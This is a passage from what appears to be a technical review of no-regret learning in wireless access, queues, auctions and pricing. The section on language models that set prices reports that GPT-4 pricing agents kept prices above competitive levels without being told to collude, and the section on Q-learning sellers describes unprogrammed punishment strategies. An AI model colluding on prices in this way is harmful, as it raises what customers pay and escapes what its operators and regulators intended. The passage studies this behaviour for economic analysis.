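Links with low ordering regret provably achieve a constant fraction of the best possible number of successes. Since a link can always wait, low regret means that roughly half or more of its attempts succeed. The links must also attempt enough transmissions, which follows from considering two cases. If a link would fail on a channel in less than a quarter of rounds, ranking that channel above waiting would increase its reward, so a link with low regret must already be transmitting often. If it would fail more often than that, other links must be transmitting heavily on that channel.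 Both cases imply many transmissions, and linear programming then gives a bound on successes relative to the optimum.

Having no ordinary regret doesn't guarantee that a link gets through often. With the ten channels above, a link that always picks the same channel has no regret against any other single channel, but gets through in only 10% of rounds instead of 65%. The oblivious link avoided this problem only because it could attempt several channels at once.

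The guarantee allows any correlation among one link's own channels, but access must be independent between links. Suppose ten links share one channel and any two of them block each other. In a tenth of rounds the channel is open to all ten, and in each of the other rounds it is open to just one of links 2 to 10, with equal odds. Link 1 transmits whenever it can, and the others never transmit. Link 1 is using the channel half the time that it is open to any given one of the others, so transmitting would earn that link nothing on average. No link has ordering regret, yet the network averages one success every ten rounds when it could have one every round.

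Learning may also be extremely slow. The theorem requires regret below $1/(4n)$ per round for $n$ links. With ten links and five channels, an algorithm that Dams and colleagues cite reaches this level in about 2,600 rounds if each link also receives feedback on what would have happened on the other channels. If each link receives feedback only on its own attempts, the cited bound is about $10^{17}$ rounds, ignoring constants, or about 5,000 years at a million rounds a second.

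### When a link can't tell jamming from interference

In Dams and colleagues' companion paper, *Jamming-Resistant Learning in Wireless Networks* (2013), the links get even less information. They share one channel, and a jammer can block up to a fraction $1-\delta$ of the rounds in any window of $T'$ rounds. When an attempt fails, a link cannot tell whether the jammer or another link caused the failure.

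With the usual payoffs, if the jammer blocks 80% of rounds, a link that is alone on the channel and always transmits earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 per round on average, so a learner would learn to wait. The learner can instead keep each choice for a phase of $T'$ rounds and count the phase as a success if at least a share $\delta/2$ of its rounds succeed, which is 10% here. The lone link then succeeds in every phase.

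The links fall short of the optimum by at most a factor proportional to $1/\delta$, and only by a constant factor if the jammer blocks exactly a share $1-\delta$ of rounds for every link. A similar constant-factor result holds for random jamming. If $T'$ is unknown, the links can learn in every round with a smaller penalty for failure, $\delta/(2-\delta)$. At $\delta=0.2$ the penalty is 0.11, and always transmitting earns the lone link 0.11 rather than −0.6, but the general guarantee weakens to a factor proportional to $1/\delta^2$. If $\delta$ is also unknown, the links have to start at the same time and test several values of $\delta$ together. Otherwise a jammer can make its interference look like interference from other links, so that the links stop transmitting.

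| Learner | What it must observe | What it chooses | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Payoff of each round | Any set of channels | Channels open independently of one another; access is independent between links or the same for all |
| Sleeping expert | Open channels, then success or failure | One open channel, or waiting | Access is independent between links |
| Jamming-resistant | Success or failure | Transmit or wait for a whole phase | One channel, blocked for at most a known share of each window |

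### Language models choosing routes

All these guarantees assume that the agents' regret becomes small. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) measured the regret of 18 agents running GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, in a repeated routing game. The game used the design of a 2009 laboratory experiment with people.

In the first network, drivers choose between two routes, and a route with $x$ drivers costs each of them $10x+210$. In equilibrium nine drivers take each route, at a cost of 300 each. The second network adds a free bridge that lets drivers combine the congestible half of each route and avoid both fixed costs of 210. Taking the bridge always saves a driver at least 30, so in equilibrium all 18 take it, and the cost to each rises to 360. This is Braess's paradox. The total cost is only about 1.2 times the minimum, well below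 the 5/2 bound.

The agents played 40 rounds. Language models have no memory between calls, so Goodyear and colleagues supplied the history in the prompt and tested eight versions of it. Each version gave an agent either the full transcript, including its own earlier reasoning, or a summary of past rounds. It showed either the agent's payoffs or its regrets, and either the agent's own choices alone or everybody's.

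The bridge network gives the clearest results. Each choice of another route adds at least 30 to a driver's regret, so the average number of drivers on the bridge implies a minimum regret per driver per round:

| Players | Average on the bridge, out of 18 | Regret, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, payoffs, everybody's choices | 4.7 | 22 |
| Summary, payoffs, everybody's choices | 10.9 | 12 |
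| Full transcript, regrets, own choices | 17.5 | 0.8 |
| Summary, regrets, own choices | 17.7 | 0.5 |
| People | 14.8 | 5 |
| Exponential weights | 13.9 | 7 |
| Exp3 | 13.8 | 7 |

The same model could therefore have negligible or high regret, depending on how the prompt presented the history. The comparison slightly favors the language models, because 40 rounds is very short for the two algorithms and the averages include the algorithms' early exploration. The environment also calculated the regrets for the agents. To calculate its own, a real driver or router would need to know the traffic on the routes it didn't take.

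In the network without the bridge, the average split was close to nine and nine in almost every version, but agents often herded onto one route in individual rounds. With full transcripts, only about 15% of agents were on the emptier route in a typical round, compared with about 40% with summaries and 50% in equilibrium. Summaries reduced regret by a factor of four to five. Agents with full transcripts tended to react only to the latest round, and some predicted that the crowd would move to a route and then chose that route themselves.

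Goodyear and colleagues measure regret against the best reply in each round, which is stricter than comparing an agent with one fixed route. Suppose 17 drivers move back and forth together between two routes and an agent always moves with them. Switching alone would save the agent 170 in any round, but staying on one route would save it only 85 per round on average. In the bridge network the two measures agree, because the best reply never changes.

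### Packets that wait

Unlike rush-hour traffic, which clears before the next day, undelivered packets stay in their queues and compete with new arrivals. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, study what happens when each queue in such a system runs its own no-regret learner.

In every round, queue $i$ receives a new packet with probability $\lambda_i$ and sends its oldest packet to one server. Server $j$ attempts the oldest packet it receives, succeeds with probability $\mu_j$, and returns all unprocessed packets to their queues. The system is stable if the expected backlog stays bounded. A central scheduler can keep it stable if, for every $k$, the $k$ fastest servers can together handle more packets than the $k$ busiest queues receive.

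Gaitonde and Tardos prove that no-regret queues are stable if a scheduler could handle twice the arrivals. Over a long window, a server either spends much of its time on old packets or is often free of them. In the second case, a queue with old packets would have had priority at that server, so its low regret means that it must have cleared many packets elsewhere. The proof requires the queues' regret to be low with high probability in every such window, which is a stronger condition than low regret on average.

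The factor of 2 is the best possible. In one example, ten queues each receive a packet in 11% of rounds and share one server that always succeeds and nine that succeed 9% of the time. If every queue always uses the fast server, each clears a packet in about 10% of rounds. This is better than the 9% at a slow server, so no queue has regret. But 1.1 packets arrive per round and only one leaves, so the backlog grows forever. The total capacity is 1.81, or 1.65 times the arrivals, and this ratio approaches 2 in larger versions of the example.

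Priority for old packets is essential, because no fixed multiple of capacity is enough if servers choose at random among the packets they receive. Many queues with little traffic can crowd the fast servers and leave a busy queue with too little service, and the capacity needed can grow at least as fast as the cube root of the number of queues.

### What patience changes

Regret doesn't account for how a different choice would have changed the later backlog, or how rivals would have reacted. *Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) gives an example where this omission lets backlogs grow. Two queues each receive a packet in 51% of rounds, and two servers succeed 100% and 49% of the time. If both queues use the fast server, each clears a packet in 50% of rounds. Neither has regret, because the slow server would have cleared only 49%, but their combined backlog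 grows by an average of 0.02 packets per round.

If one queue sends a few packets to the slow server, the system becomes stable. The other queue faces less competition and catches up, so its packets are younger. The first queue then has priority more often when it returns to the fast server. Both gain in the long run, although the first queue now has regret.

Patient queues, which choose fixed probabilities to minimise their long-run backlog growth, need only $e/(e-1)$, or about 1.58, times the capacity that a scheduler would need. However, this result lacks much of the appeal of no-regret analysis because it holds at Nash equilibria, where every queue already uses its best probabilities given the others', and doesn't provide a learning rule for reaching one.

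### One packet of buffer

Changing the servers can help more than changing the queues. In *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, Palma Foster and Tardos (2026) let each server hold one packet until the server processes it successfully. A queue now earns its payoff when a server accepts its packet. Using a server makes it unavailable for a random time, so availability depends on past actions, unlike in the wireless models.

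For a single queue that always has packets to send, they prove that any no-regret learner clears packets at a rate of at least

$$\frac{\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad \rho=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{1-\mu_j}.$$

With two servers that each succeed half the time, $\rho=2$ and the rate is 2/3. A queue that picks a server at random achieves exactly this rate and has no regret. Alternating between the servers raises the rate to 3/4, because each server gets two chances to finish before its next packet arrives. In the worst case, a no-regret learner achieves 77% of the best possible rate. In simulations, Exp3 ended up close to the behavior that gives the lower bound.

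With many queues, the extra capacity needed depends on the highest arrival rate. If no arrival rate exceeds $\lambda_{\max}$, a factor of $1/(1-\lambda_{\max})$ is enough, and no smaller factor works in general. For arrival rates up to 1/2, this factor is 2; earlier work by Abel and colleagues had shown only that it was between 2 and 3. For rates up to 0.11, the factor is 1.12, and the servers no longer need information about which packets are oldest.

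The ten queues that overwhelmed the fast server would therefore be stable with one-packet buffers, even if that server failed very occasionally. The buffer lets an idle slow server accept a packet at once, however long processing takes, so a queue that kept waiting for the fast server would have high regret.

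## Repeated markets: revenue, manipulation and collusion

No-regret bidders in a first-price auction can leave the seller with as little as 26% of the second-highest value. A seller that exploits a buyer's learning algorithm can take almost everything the goods are worth to the buyer. A welfare guarantee is compatible with both outcomes because payments only transfer money between the seller and the bidders.

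### How little the seller can earn

Suppose two bidders each value an item at 1. In the Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction, both bid 1 and the seller gets the full value. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, construct a CCE in which the bidders always make the same bid and each wins half the time. The bid varies from round to round, and the probability that it is at most $x$ is

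$$F(x)=\frac{1}{e\,(1-x)}\qquad\text{for }0\le x\le 1-\tfrac1e.$$

Both bidders bid 0 in 37% of rounds and never bid more than 0.63. The seller gets $1-2/e$, or 0.26, on average, and each bidder earns 0.37. A bidder that switched to a fixed bid $x$ would win with probability $F(x)$ and earn $(1-x)F(x)$, which is also 0.37 for every $x$ in this range, so neither bidder has any regret.

Feldman and colleagues prove that revenue can't fall below this share of the second-highest value in any CCE. The minimum rises with the number of bidders. When $n$ bidders all have the same value, it is $1-n/e^{n-1}$ of that value, or 59% with three bidders and 91% with five.

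Correlated equilibria rule out such low prices. In the example, a bidder could bid 0.01 whenever it was going to bid 0, and would then win all of those rounds instead of half of them. The general proof works the same way. If the winning bid is sometimes below the second-highest value, one of the top two bidders wins at most half of the cheapest rounds, and it could win all of them by bidding slightly more whenever it was going to bid low. A fixed bid can't do this without changing what the bidder does in every other round.

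| Equilibrium of a first-price auction with known values | Lowest welfare, as a share of the optimum | Lowest revenue, as a share of the second-highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 100% | 100% |
| Correlated | 100% | 100% |
| Coarse correlated, no bids above value | 81% | 26% |
| Coarse correlated | 63% | 26% |

In the 81% case, one bidder values the item at 1 and the other at about 0.73, and the bidder with the higher value wins only 32% of the time. The 63% case requires a bidder to bid more than it values the item, which few owners would let their software do.

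Independent learners would struggle to stay in such equilibria because they would have to keep changing their bids in step with each other. The 26% is therefore a limit on what an analyst can conclude from no regret alone and a poor forecast of actual revenue.

### Steering a learner

The benchmark for manipulation is the Stackelberg value, the most a leader can earn by committing to one strategy, possibly randomized, when the other player best-responds to it. Under mild assumptions, a leader can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner by playing nearly that strategy in every round, since the learner eventually finds its best response. Against some learners, a leader can earn far more by changing its strategy over time.

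Mean-based learners are vulnerable in this way. In every round, a mean-based learner assigns probability at most $\gamma$ to any action whose average past payoff is more than $\gamma$ below the best action's, where $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Exponential weights and Exp3 are mean-based. A leader who knows the payoffs can predict such a learner's next move from its running payoff totals, and can influence those totals.

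Hartline's review explains the method with a game from Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. The leader chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader gains only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. If the leader commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the leader loses 2. If the leader plays Down half the time or less, Right gives the leader at most 0 on average. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

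Suppose the leader plays Up for 1,000 rounds and then Down for 1,000 rounds, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Totals at the end for Left, Middle and Right | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | Up | Left | 100, −1,000, 0 | 0 |
| 1,001–1,100 | Down | Left | 0, −900, 0 | 0 |
| 1,101–2,000 | Down | Right | −900, 0, 0 | 1,800 |

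The leader averages 0.9 per round instead of 0. Exponential weights switches more gradually, which slightly lowers the leader's average. The learner earns nothing overall, but no fixed action would have earned more, so its regret is zero. In the last 900 rounds, it could have earned 1 per round by playing Middle, but Middle's total had not yet made up its losses from the first phase.

Manipulation of this kind isn't always possible. Deng and colleagues show that a leader can't beat the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions or if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number. Manipulation may also take too long. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes mean-based learners against which a leader needs exponentially many rounds even to get close to the Stackelberg value.

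### Why low swap regret protects a learner

The learner would have earned 900 more over the 2,000 rounds if it had played Middle whenever it played Right, so its swap regret was 0.45 per round. An algorithm with vanishing swap regret has to correct this mistake. After it switches to Right, it evaluates Right on the rounds when it plays Right, and Middle is better on those rounds almost immediately.

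The general argument sorts the rounds by the learner's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which the learner plays $b$, let $\alpha^b$ be the frequencies of the leader's actions in those rounds, and let $\rho_b$ be how much more per round the learner would have earned there with the best single replacement. If $\rho_b=0$, then $b$ is a best reply to $\alpha^b$. The leader's average payoff in those rounds is then at most its Stackelberg value $\mathrm{SV}$, because it could have committed to $\alpha^b$ from the start. A positive $\rho_b$ can add at most $C\rho_b$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game. Overall, the leader earns at most

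$$\sum_b\beta_b\big(\mathrm{SV}+C\rho_b\big)=\mathrm{SV}+C\cdot(\text{swap regret}).$$

The constant can be large. Hartline gives a game in which the learner's better action earns it only $\epsilon$ more than its worse action, which gives the leader 1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a learner with swap regret of 0.005 per round can give the leader 0.5 per round more than the Stackelberg value. A small measured regret is therefore weak protection when the learner is nearly indifferent between actions that matter a lot to someone else.

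Low swap regret also takes longer to reach. The standard construction runs one ordinary learner for each action. In each round, it chooses action probabilities that stay the same whether the agent picks an action directly or picks a learner with those same probabilities and follows its advice. Each learner then covers the rounds in which the agent plays its action. With ten actions and full feedback, the bound guarantees a swap regret of 0.05 after about 37,000 rounds, compared with 3,700 for the same level of ordinary regret.

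*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that low swap regret is necessary in general to limit a leader to about its Stackelberg value, because for any algorithm without it, there is a game in which the leader can earn substantially more.

### Selling to a learning buyer

Low swap regret for each type is not enough when the learner has private information. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The buyer's value for the item is drawn at random each round and is 1/4 half of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time and 1 the remaining quarter. The best constant price earns the seller 1/4 per round. The buyer runs a separate mean-based learner for each value.

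The seller offers two bids, 0 and 1. A bid of 0 never wins and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins and is free in the first half of the rounds but costs 1 in the second half.

| Buyer's value | Bids 1 until | Average payoff when it has this value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Two-thirds of the way through | 0 |
| 1/2 | The end | 0 |
| 1 | The end | 1/2 |

When the value is 1/2, bidding 1 earns the buyer 1/2 per round in the first half and loses 1/2 per round in the second. The running total stays positive until the last round, so the learner keeps overpaying. When the value is 1/4, the total falls to zero after two-thirds of the rounds. The seller earns an average of 1/3 per round, a third more than with the best constant price.

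With more bids and more careful timing, the seller can earn almost 1/2 per round, which is the item's full average value to the buyer. The same scheme works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need a prior either. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

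The scheme works only if the buyer is willing to bid above its value. If it isn't, the seller can still profit from a first-price auction with a minimum bid that falls over time. In the example, a minimum of 1/2 for the first third of the rounds and 1/4 afterwards earns 7/24, or about 0.29. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 long after the minimum drops, because a bid of 1/4 would have won nothing in the early rounds and its total payoff never overtakes that of bidding 1/2.

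Each of the buyer's three learners in the first scheme has only two actions, so no ordinary regret also means no swap regret. The seller still earns more than its Stackelberg value of 1/4. The buyer's mistake shows up only when types are compared. With a value of 1/2, the buyer would have earned 1/6 per round instead of nothing if it had copied what it did with a value of 1/4 and stopped two-thirds of the way through.

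Braverman and colleagues add this comparison to the algorithm, so the buyer also has no regret about not acting as if its value were lower. The seller can then earn no more than it would with the best constant price. This is because a buyer who wouldn't gain by imitating a lower value satisfies the same constraints as a buyer in an auction where truthful bidding is optimal, and a constant price earns the seller the most among such auctions.

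### A condition for games with types

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, find the exact condition for two-player games with types. The difficulty is that a plan covering several types can break down into pure plans in more than one way. A buyer who bids high half the time for each of two types could be mixing "high for both" with "low for both", or mixing the two plans that bid high for just one type. A rule that replaces whole plans may have a different effect in each case.

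Their measure, profile swap regret, gives the learner the most favourable interpretation. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two players' plans in round $t$, each with an action or a mixture of actions for every type, and let $\phi$ be the average of their products $x_t\otimes y_t$ over the log. This average contains enough information to calculate both players' average payoffs. Now write $\phi$ as a mixture of fixed pairs of plans $(x_k,y_k)$ with weights $\lambda_k$, and ask how much the learner would have gained by best-responding within each pair. Per round, the profile swap regret is the smallest total gain over all such mixtures:

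$$\min_{\phi=\sum_k\lambda_k\,x_k\otimes y_k}\;\sum_k\lambda_k\Big[\max_x u(x,y_k)-u(x_k,y_k)\Big].$$

If the learner's profile swap regret is zero, the log of play is equivalent to a mixture of situations in which the opponent committed to a plan and the learner best-responded, so the opponent can't have earned more than its Stackelberg value. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that an algorithm is safe from manipulation if and only if its profile swap regret vanishes against every opponent.

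An efficient algorithm can keep profile swap regret low, with regret per round shrinking like $1/\sqrt T$. However, calculating the profile swap regret of a given log is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. A buyer can protect itself with a fast algorithm, but an outsider may be unable to check from the log whether it has done so. The algorithm also needs the opponent's whole plan after each round, which a real buyer often can't see.

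Fujii's untruthful swap regret includes a learner's regret at not having imitated another type, so it covers the mistake in the auction example. It belongs to a family of measures that are easier to minimise, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that it is unclear what protection this family offers in general.

### What owners tell their agents

People who use learning agents also have to decide what to tell them before any learning starts. An advertiser tells its bidding software what a click is worth, and a firm tells its pricing software its costs. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, ask whether the owner should report these values truthfully.

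In one example, two firms choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each firm's cost is 1/2 per unit. In this kind of game, the average play of any no-regret learners approaches the only Nash equilibrium, so the outcome depends on the reported costs but not on which no-regret algorithms the firms use.

| Reported costs | Quantities | Price | True profits |
|---|---|---|---|
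| 1/2 and 1/2 (both honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

A firm that understates its cost makes its own agent produce too much, but the rival's agent responds by producing less, and the firm earns more profit. A report of 3/8 gives it exactly the profit of a Stackelberg leader. But the rival has the same incentive. The last row shows the equilibrium of the reporting game, where both firms earn less, and their customers pay less, than if both firms had reported honestly.

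The firm that reports a cost of 3/8 has regret when measured by its true cost. Against a rival quantity of 1/8, it could have produced 3/16 and earned about 0.035 instead of 0.031. This calculation holds the rival's quantity fixed, but the rival would have expanded if the firm had produced less. So an owner can prefer an agent with positive regret, and an analyst who assumes no regret for the owner's true costs may be wrong even if the software works perfectly.

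In variants of matching pennies, either owner can gain by misreporting alone, but when both misreport in equilibrium, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In games where one player has a dominant strategy, that player's owner gains from misreporting whenever the player's Stackelberg outcome differs from the outcome under honest reporting, provided the software accepts a wide enough range of reports.

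According to *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, owners who bid through learning agents have a dominant strategy of reporting their values honestly to those agents in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. This reverses the usual advice for people bidding directly, who should be honest in second-price auctions. Once one agent reliably wins a second-price auction, the other earns nothing from any losing bid, so nothing pushes its bids up to its value and the winner often pays very little. An owner whose value is slightly lower than the other owner's may therefore do better by overstating it and winning at these low prices.

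Whether to use a no-regret learner is a similar choice. If the rival uses one, a firm can commit to a strategy that earns at least as much as any Nash equilibrium. In the production game, a firm that always produced 1/4 would earn 1/32 against a learner. If both firms did this, the price would equal their cost and neither would earn anything. The case for learning is stronger when the owner knows little about its opponents. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that in games without types, no algorithm does asymptotically better than a no-swap-regret learner against every opponent. They add that some standard no-regret algorithms lack this property, so an owner who wants a general-purpose learner has good reason to choose one with low swap regret.

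### Algorithms that learn to punish

The reports in the production game pushed prices down, but pricing algorithms can also push them up. Suppose two sellers have the same payoffs as the two wireless devices, with a high price in place of low power and a low price in place of high power. If both always charge the high price, each earns 3 but has a regret of 1 per round. No-regret learners therefore can't both keep charging the high price indefinitely, but other algorithms can.

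Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each state. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two Q-learning sellers choose among 15 prices, with the previous round's prices as the state. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, the sellers typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competition. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Nobody had programmed this punishment, so, as Hartline notes, a regulator who inspected the source code would find no intent to collude.

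In their main market, each firm's cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. If both firms charge 1.80, each earns 0.327 per round, compared with 0.223 under competition. A firm that always charged 1.60 against a rival at 1.80 would earn 0.363. Each firm's ordinary regret is therefore about 0.037 per round, and its swap regret is at least as high. Policy regret may be low, because a firm that actually switched to 1.60 would set off a price war.

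### High prices by mistake

Some algorithms reach high prices without punishment. In the two-price market, suppose both sellers once charged the low price and earned 1, and both now charge the high price and earn 3. A seller that updates only the estimate for the price it charges still estimates that the low price earns 1. Undercutting would now earn 4, but the seller rarely tries it, so the estimate doesn't get corrected. The seller's regret is again 1 per round.

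Such an algorithm treats each price as if its payoffs came from a fixed distribution, when they depend on the rival's behavior. Hartline's review describes several studies of this kind of error. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared Q-learning sellers that had no memory of past prices, and so could not learn to punish. Sellers that saw what every price would have earned reached competitive prices, while those that saw only their own payoff reached higher ones. Hansen, Misra and Pai also found high prices with the upper confidence bound algorithm, which picks the price with the highest plausible payoff. That algorithm is reliable when demand doesn't change, but it is deterministic, so it can't guarantee no regret against a rival that adapts.

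Exp3 also receives only its own payoff as feedback, but it corrects for how rarely it tries each price, and its guarantee holds for any sequence of rival prices. The high prices here come from how these algorithms use limited feedback, which doesn't by itself make high prices inevitable.

### Language models that set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learning sellers with agents running GPT-4. The market had the same form of demand as in Calvano and colleagues' study. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw its cost, recent prices and profits, and its own earlier notes, and then set a price. The instructions did not mention collusion.

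The agents reached prices above the competitive level within those 300 rounds, whereas Q-learning had needed hundreds of thousands. Agents told to put long-run profit first and do nothing to undermine it charged more than agents also reminded that undercutting usually means selling more, but both groups charged more than the competitive price. The agents' written plans suggested that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars.

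Steady prices above the competitive level imply ordinary regret for at least one seller, because steady play without regret would be a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in this market is competitive. The agents' plans suggest that they accept this regret because they expect their rivals to react, while the regret calculation assumes that rivals do not. The experiment used an old model and a simple market, so the price levels may not carry over to current systems. The sensitivity to wording is harder to dismiss, because Goodyear and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in the regret of agents choosing routes.

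### High prices without regret

Low ordinary regret does not guarantee low prices. Feldman and colleagues' auction is equivalent to a market in which two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper one. A bid of $x$ in the auction becomes a price of $1-x$, and the payoffs stay the same. In the corresponding CCE, the sellers always post the same price as each other. That price averages 0.74, compared with a competitive price of 0, and each seller earns 0.37 with no ordinary regret. With three sellers, the highest possible average price in a CCE is 0.41, and with five it is 0.09.

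This cannot happen in a correlated equilibrium of this market, because the price is then always 0. Hartline therefore proposes defining competitive behavior as vanishing swap regret. Any seller can meet this standard through its choice of algorithm, whatever its rivals do. Hartline and co-authors have designed statistical tests for it.

But prices can stay high if only one seller meets the standard. Suppose one seller draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 in every round, and the other is a learner. At a price of $p$, the learner wins with probability $1-p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so it settles on 1/2 and earns 0.25. The first seller sells whenever its price is below 1/2 and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer therefore pays 0.375 on average, although neither seller threatens the other and the learner has no swap regret.

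The first seller has high regret, because against a rival that always charges 1/2 it could have charged slightly less and earned almost 0.5 per round. But the learner would have undercut any constant price, leaving the first seller with nothing. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, a 2025 paper by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and co-authors, proves more generally that if one seller deploys any no-regret algorithm and the other then uses any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would, prices end up well above the competitive level. The paper also gives pairs of algorithms that keep prices close to the monopoly level without threats, even though neither seller could gain by switching to a different algorithm.

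Hartline's definition would classify the random seller as non-competitive, but Hartline points out that a seller who deliberately keeps prices high looks the same as one who doesn't know what to charge.

Owners of learning agents can collude more directly by paying each other. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have values of 1 and 0.8. With honest bids, the first pays 0.8 and earns 0.2. If the first offers the second 0.1 for every round in which the second bids zero, the second's agent learns to bid zero, and the first earns 0.9 while the seller gets nothing. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that, for any regret-minimising agents, a single-item second-price auction without such payments is unstable when the top two values differ. Both agents can have no regret once their payoffs include the side payments, so a regret test would not detect the arrangement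 unless the tester knew about the payments.

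## Whether deployed AI systems behave like no-regret learners

In a week of data from search-advertising auctions, about 30% of the ads in a typical account had bids consistent with almost no regret. The others earned up to 40% less than they would have with their best fixed bid. Low-regret guarantees are proved for particular algorithms, and how far they apply to a deployed system depends on the kind of system.

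| System | Is low regret proved, measured or assumed? | Does the system respond to its type? |
|---|---|---|
| Bidding software built on online learning | Proved for the algorithm; measured in advertising auctions, with mixed results | Partly: each ad has its own bid, but one bid covers many searches |
| Pricing software of unknown design | Assumed, unless an audit measures it | Unknown, and an audit may not reveal it |
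| Language-model agents | Measured in small games; proved only for tiny models trained for the purpose | Untested in the experiments below, which kept types fixed |

### Inferring regret from bids

A bidder's regret depends on how much the bidder values the item, which outsiders rarely know. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) treat the value and the regret as two unknowns and find every pair consistent with the auction log.

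Take any constant bid $b'$ the bidder could have made instead. Let $\Delta P(b')$ be the resulting change in its average chance of winning, and $\Delta C(b')$ the change in its average payment. A platform that knows the rivals' bids can calculate both. If the item is worth $v$, the switch would have earned the bidder $v\,\Delta P(b')-\Delta C(b')$ more per round, so a regret of at most $\epsilon$ requires

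$$v\,\Delta P(b')-\Delta C(b')\;\le\;\epsilon\qquad\text{for every }b'.$$

Each alternative bid therefore gives one linear constraint on $v$ and $\epsilon$.

The four-round log used earlier to define regret shows how this works. In a first-price auction, the rival bid 0.15, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.25, and the bidder bid 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The bidder won half the rounds and paid 0.2 per round on average. An analyst who has this log but doesn't know the value gets these constraints:

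| Constant bid | Change in share of rounds won | Change in average payment | Regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1/2 | −0.20 | 0.20 − v/2 |
| 0.2 | −1/4 | −0.15 | 0.15 − v/4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | +1/4 | +0.10 | v/4 − 0.10 |
| 0.7 | +1/2 | +0.50 | v/2 − 0.50 |

The regret is at least 0.05 whatever the item is worth, because a constant bid of 0.3 would have won just as often for less money. If the regret is exactly 0.05, the value must be between 0.4 and 0.6. If the regret may be as high as 0.1, the value can be from 0.2 to 0.8.

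To get a single estimate, an analyst can pick the value with the lowest regret. When several values tie, *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) takes the midpoint, which is 0.5 here. But in the original example the item was worth 0.8 and the regret was 0.1. Choosing the lowest regret assumes the bidder did as well as the data allow, so it can underestimate the regret and get the value badly wrong. A later method by Noam Nisan and Gali Noti averages all the candidate values, giving more weight to those with lower regret. Hartline reports that this method predicted better than classical models in several experiments with people.

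The estimates improve with more data almost as fast as estimates from a method that assumes a Nash equilibrium. With $N$ sampled auctions, the error in the estimated set of pairs shrinks like $((\ln N)/N)^{1/3}$ under weak conditions, compared with $N^{-1/3}$ for the equilibrium method. Ignoring constants, the error with a million auctions is about 2.4 times as large, and it would take about 17 times as many auctions to match the equilibrium method's error.

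### A week of search advertising

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to nine advertisers' accounts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, because these advertisers probably used bidding software. Bing ranked ads by bid times a quality score. For each click, an advertiser paid the lowest bid that would have kept its position. Nekipelov and colleagues cite a proof that no-regret bidders in this kind of auction achieve at least 30% of the best possible welfare.

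For each ad, they estimated the value per click that minimized the shortfall between the ad's profit and what the best fixed bid would have earned at that value. The shortfall was under 0.01% for almost 30% of ads, including those with negative regret. For the other 70%, it was spread roughly evenly between zero and 40%, which implies an average of about 14% over all ads. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values, and the fraction was slightly smaller for ads with larger shortfalls.

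Nekipelov and colleagues think the ads with larger shortfalls were still in a learning phase. New campaigns started daily in this market, so some ads may never have left that phase.

Shortfalls of this size weaken a welfare guarantee but do not eliminate it. If every bidder in a first-price auction earns at least a share $1-\delta$ of what its best fixed bid would have earned, the smoothness proof guarantees $(1-\delta)$ times the usual 63% of the best possible welfare. The guarantee is 50% if every bidder falls short by 20%, and 38% if every bidder falls short by 40%.

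The figures cover a select group, since most advertisers probably don't change their bids several times an hour. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) also shows value-regret sets for nine frequent bid changers in each of six markets.

### Bidders whose values change

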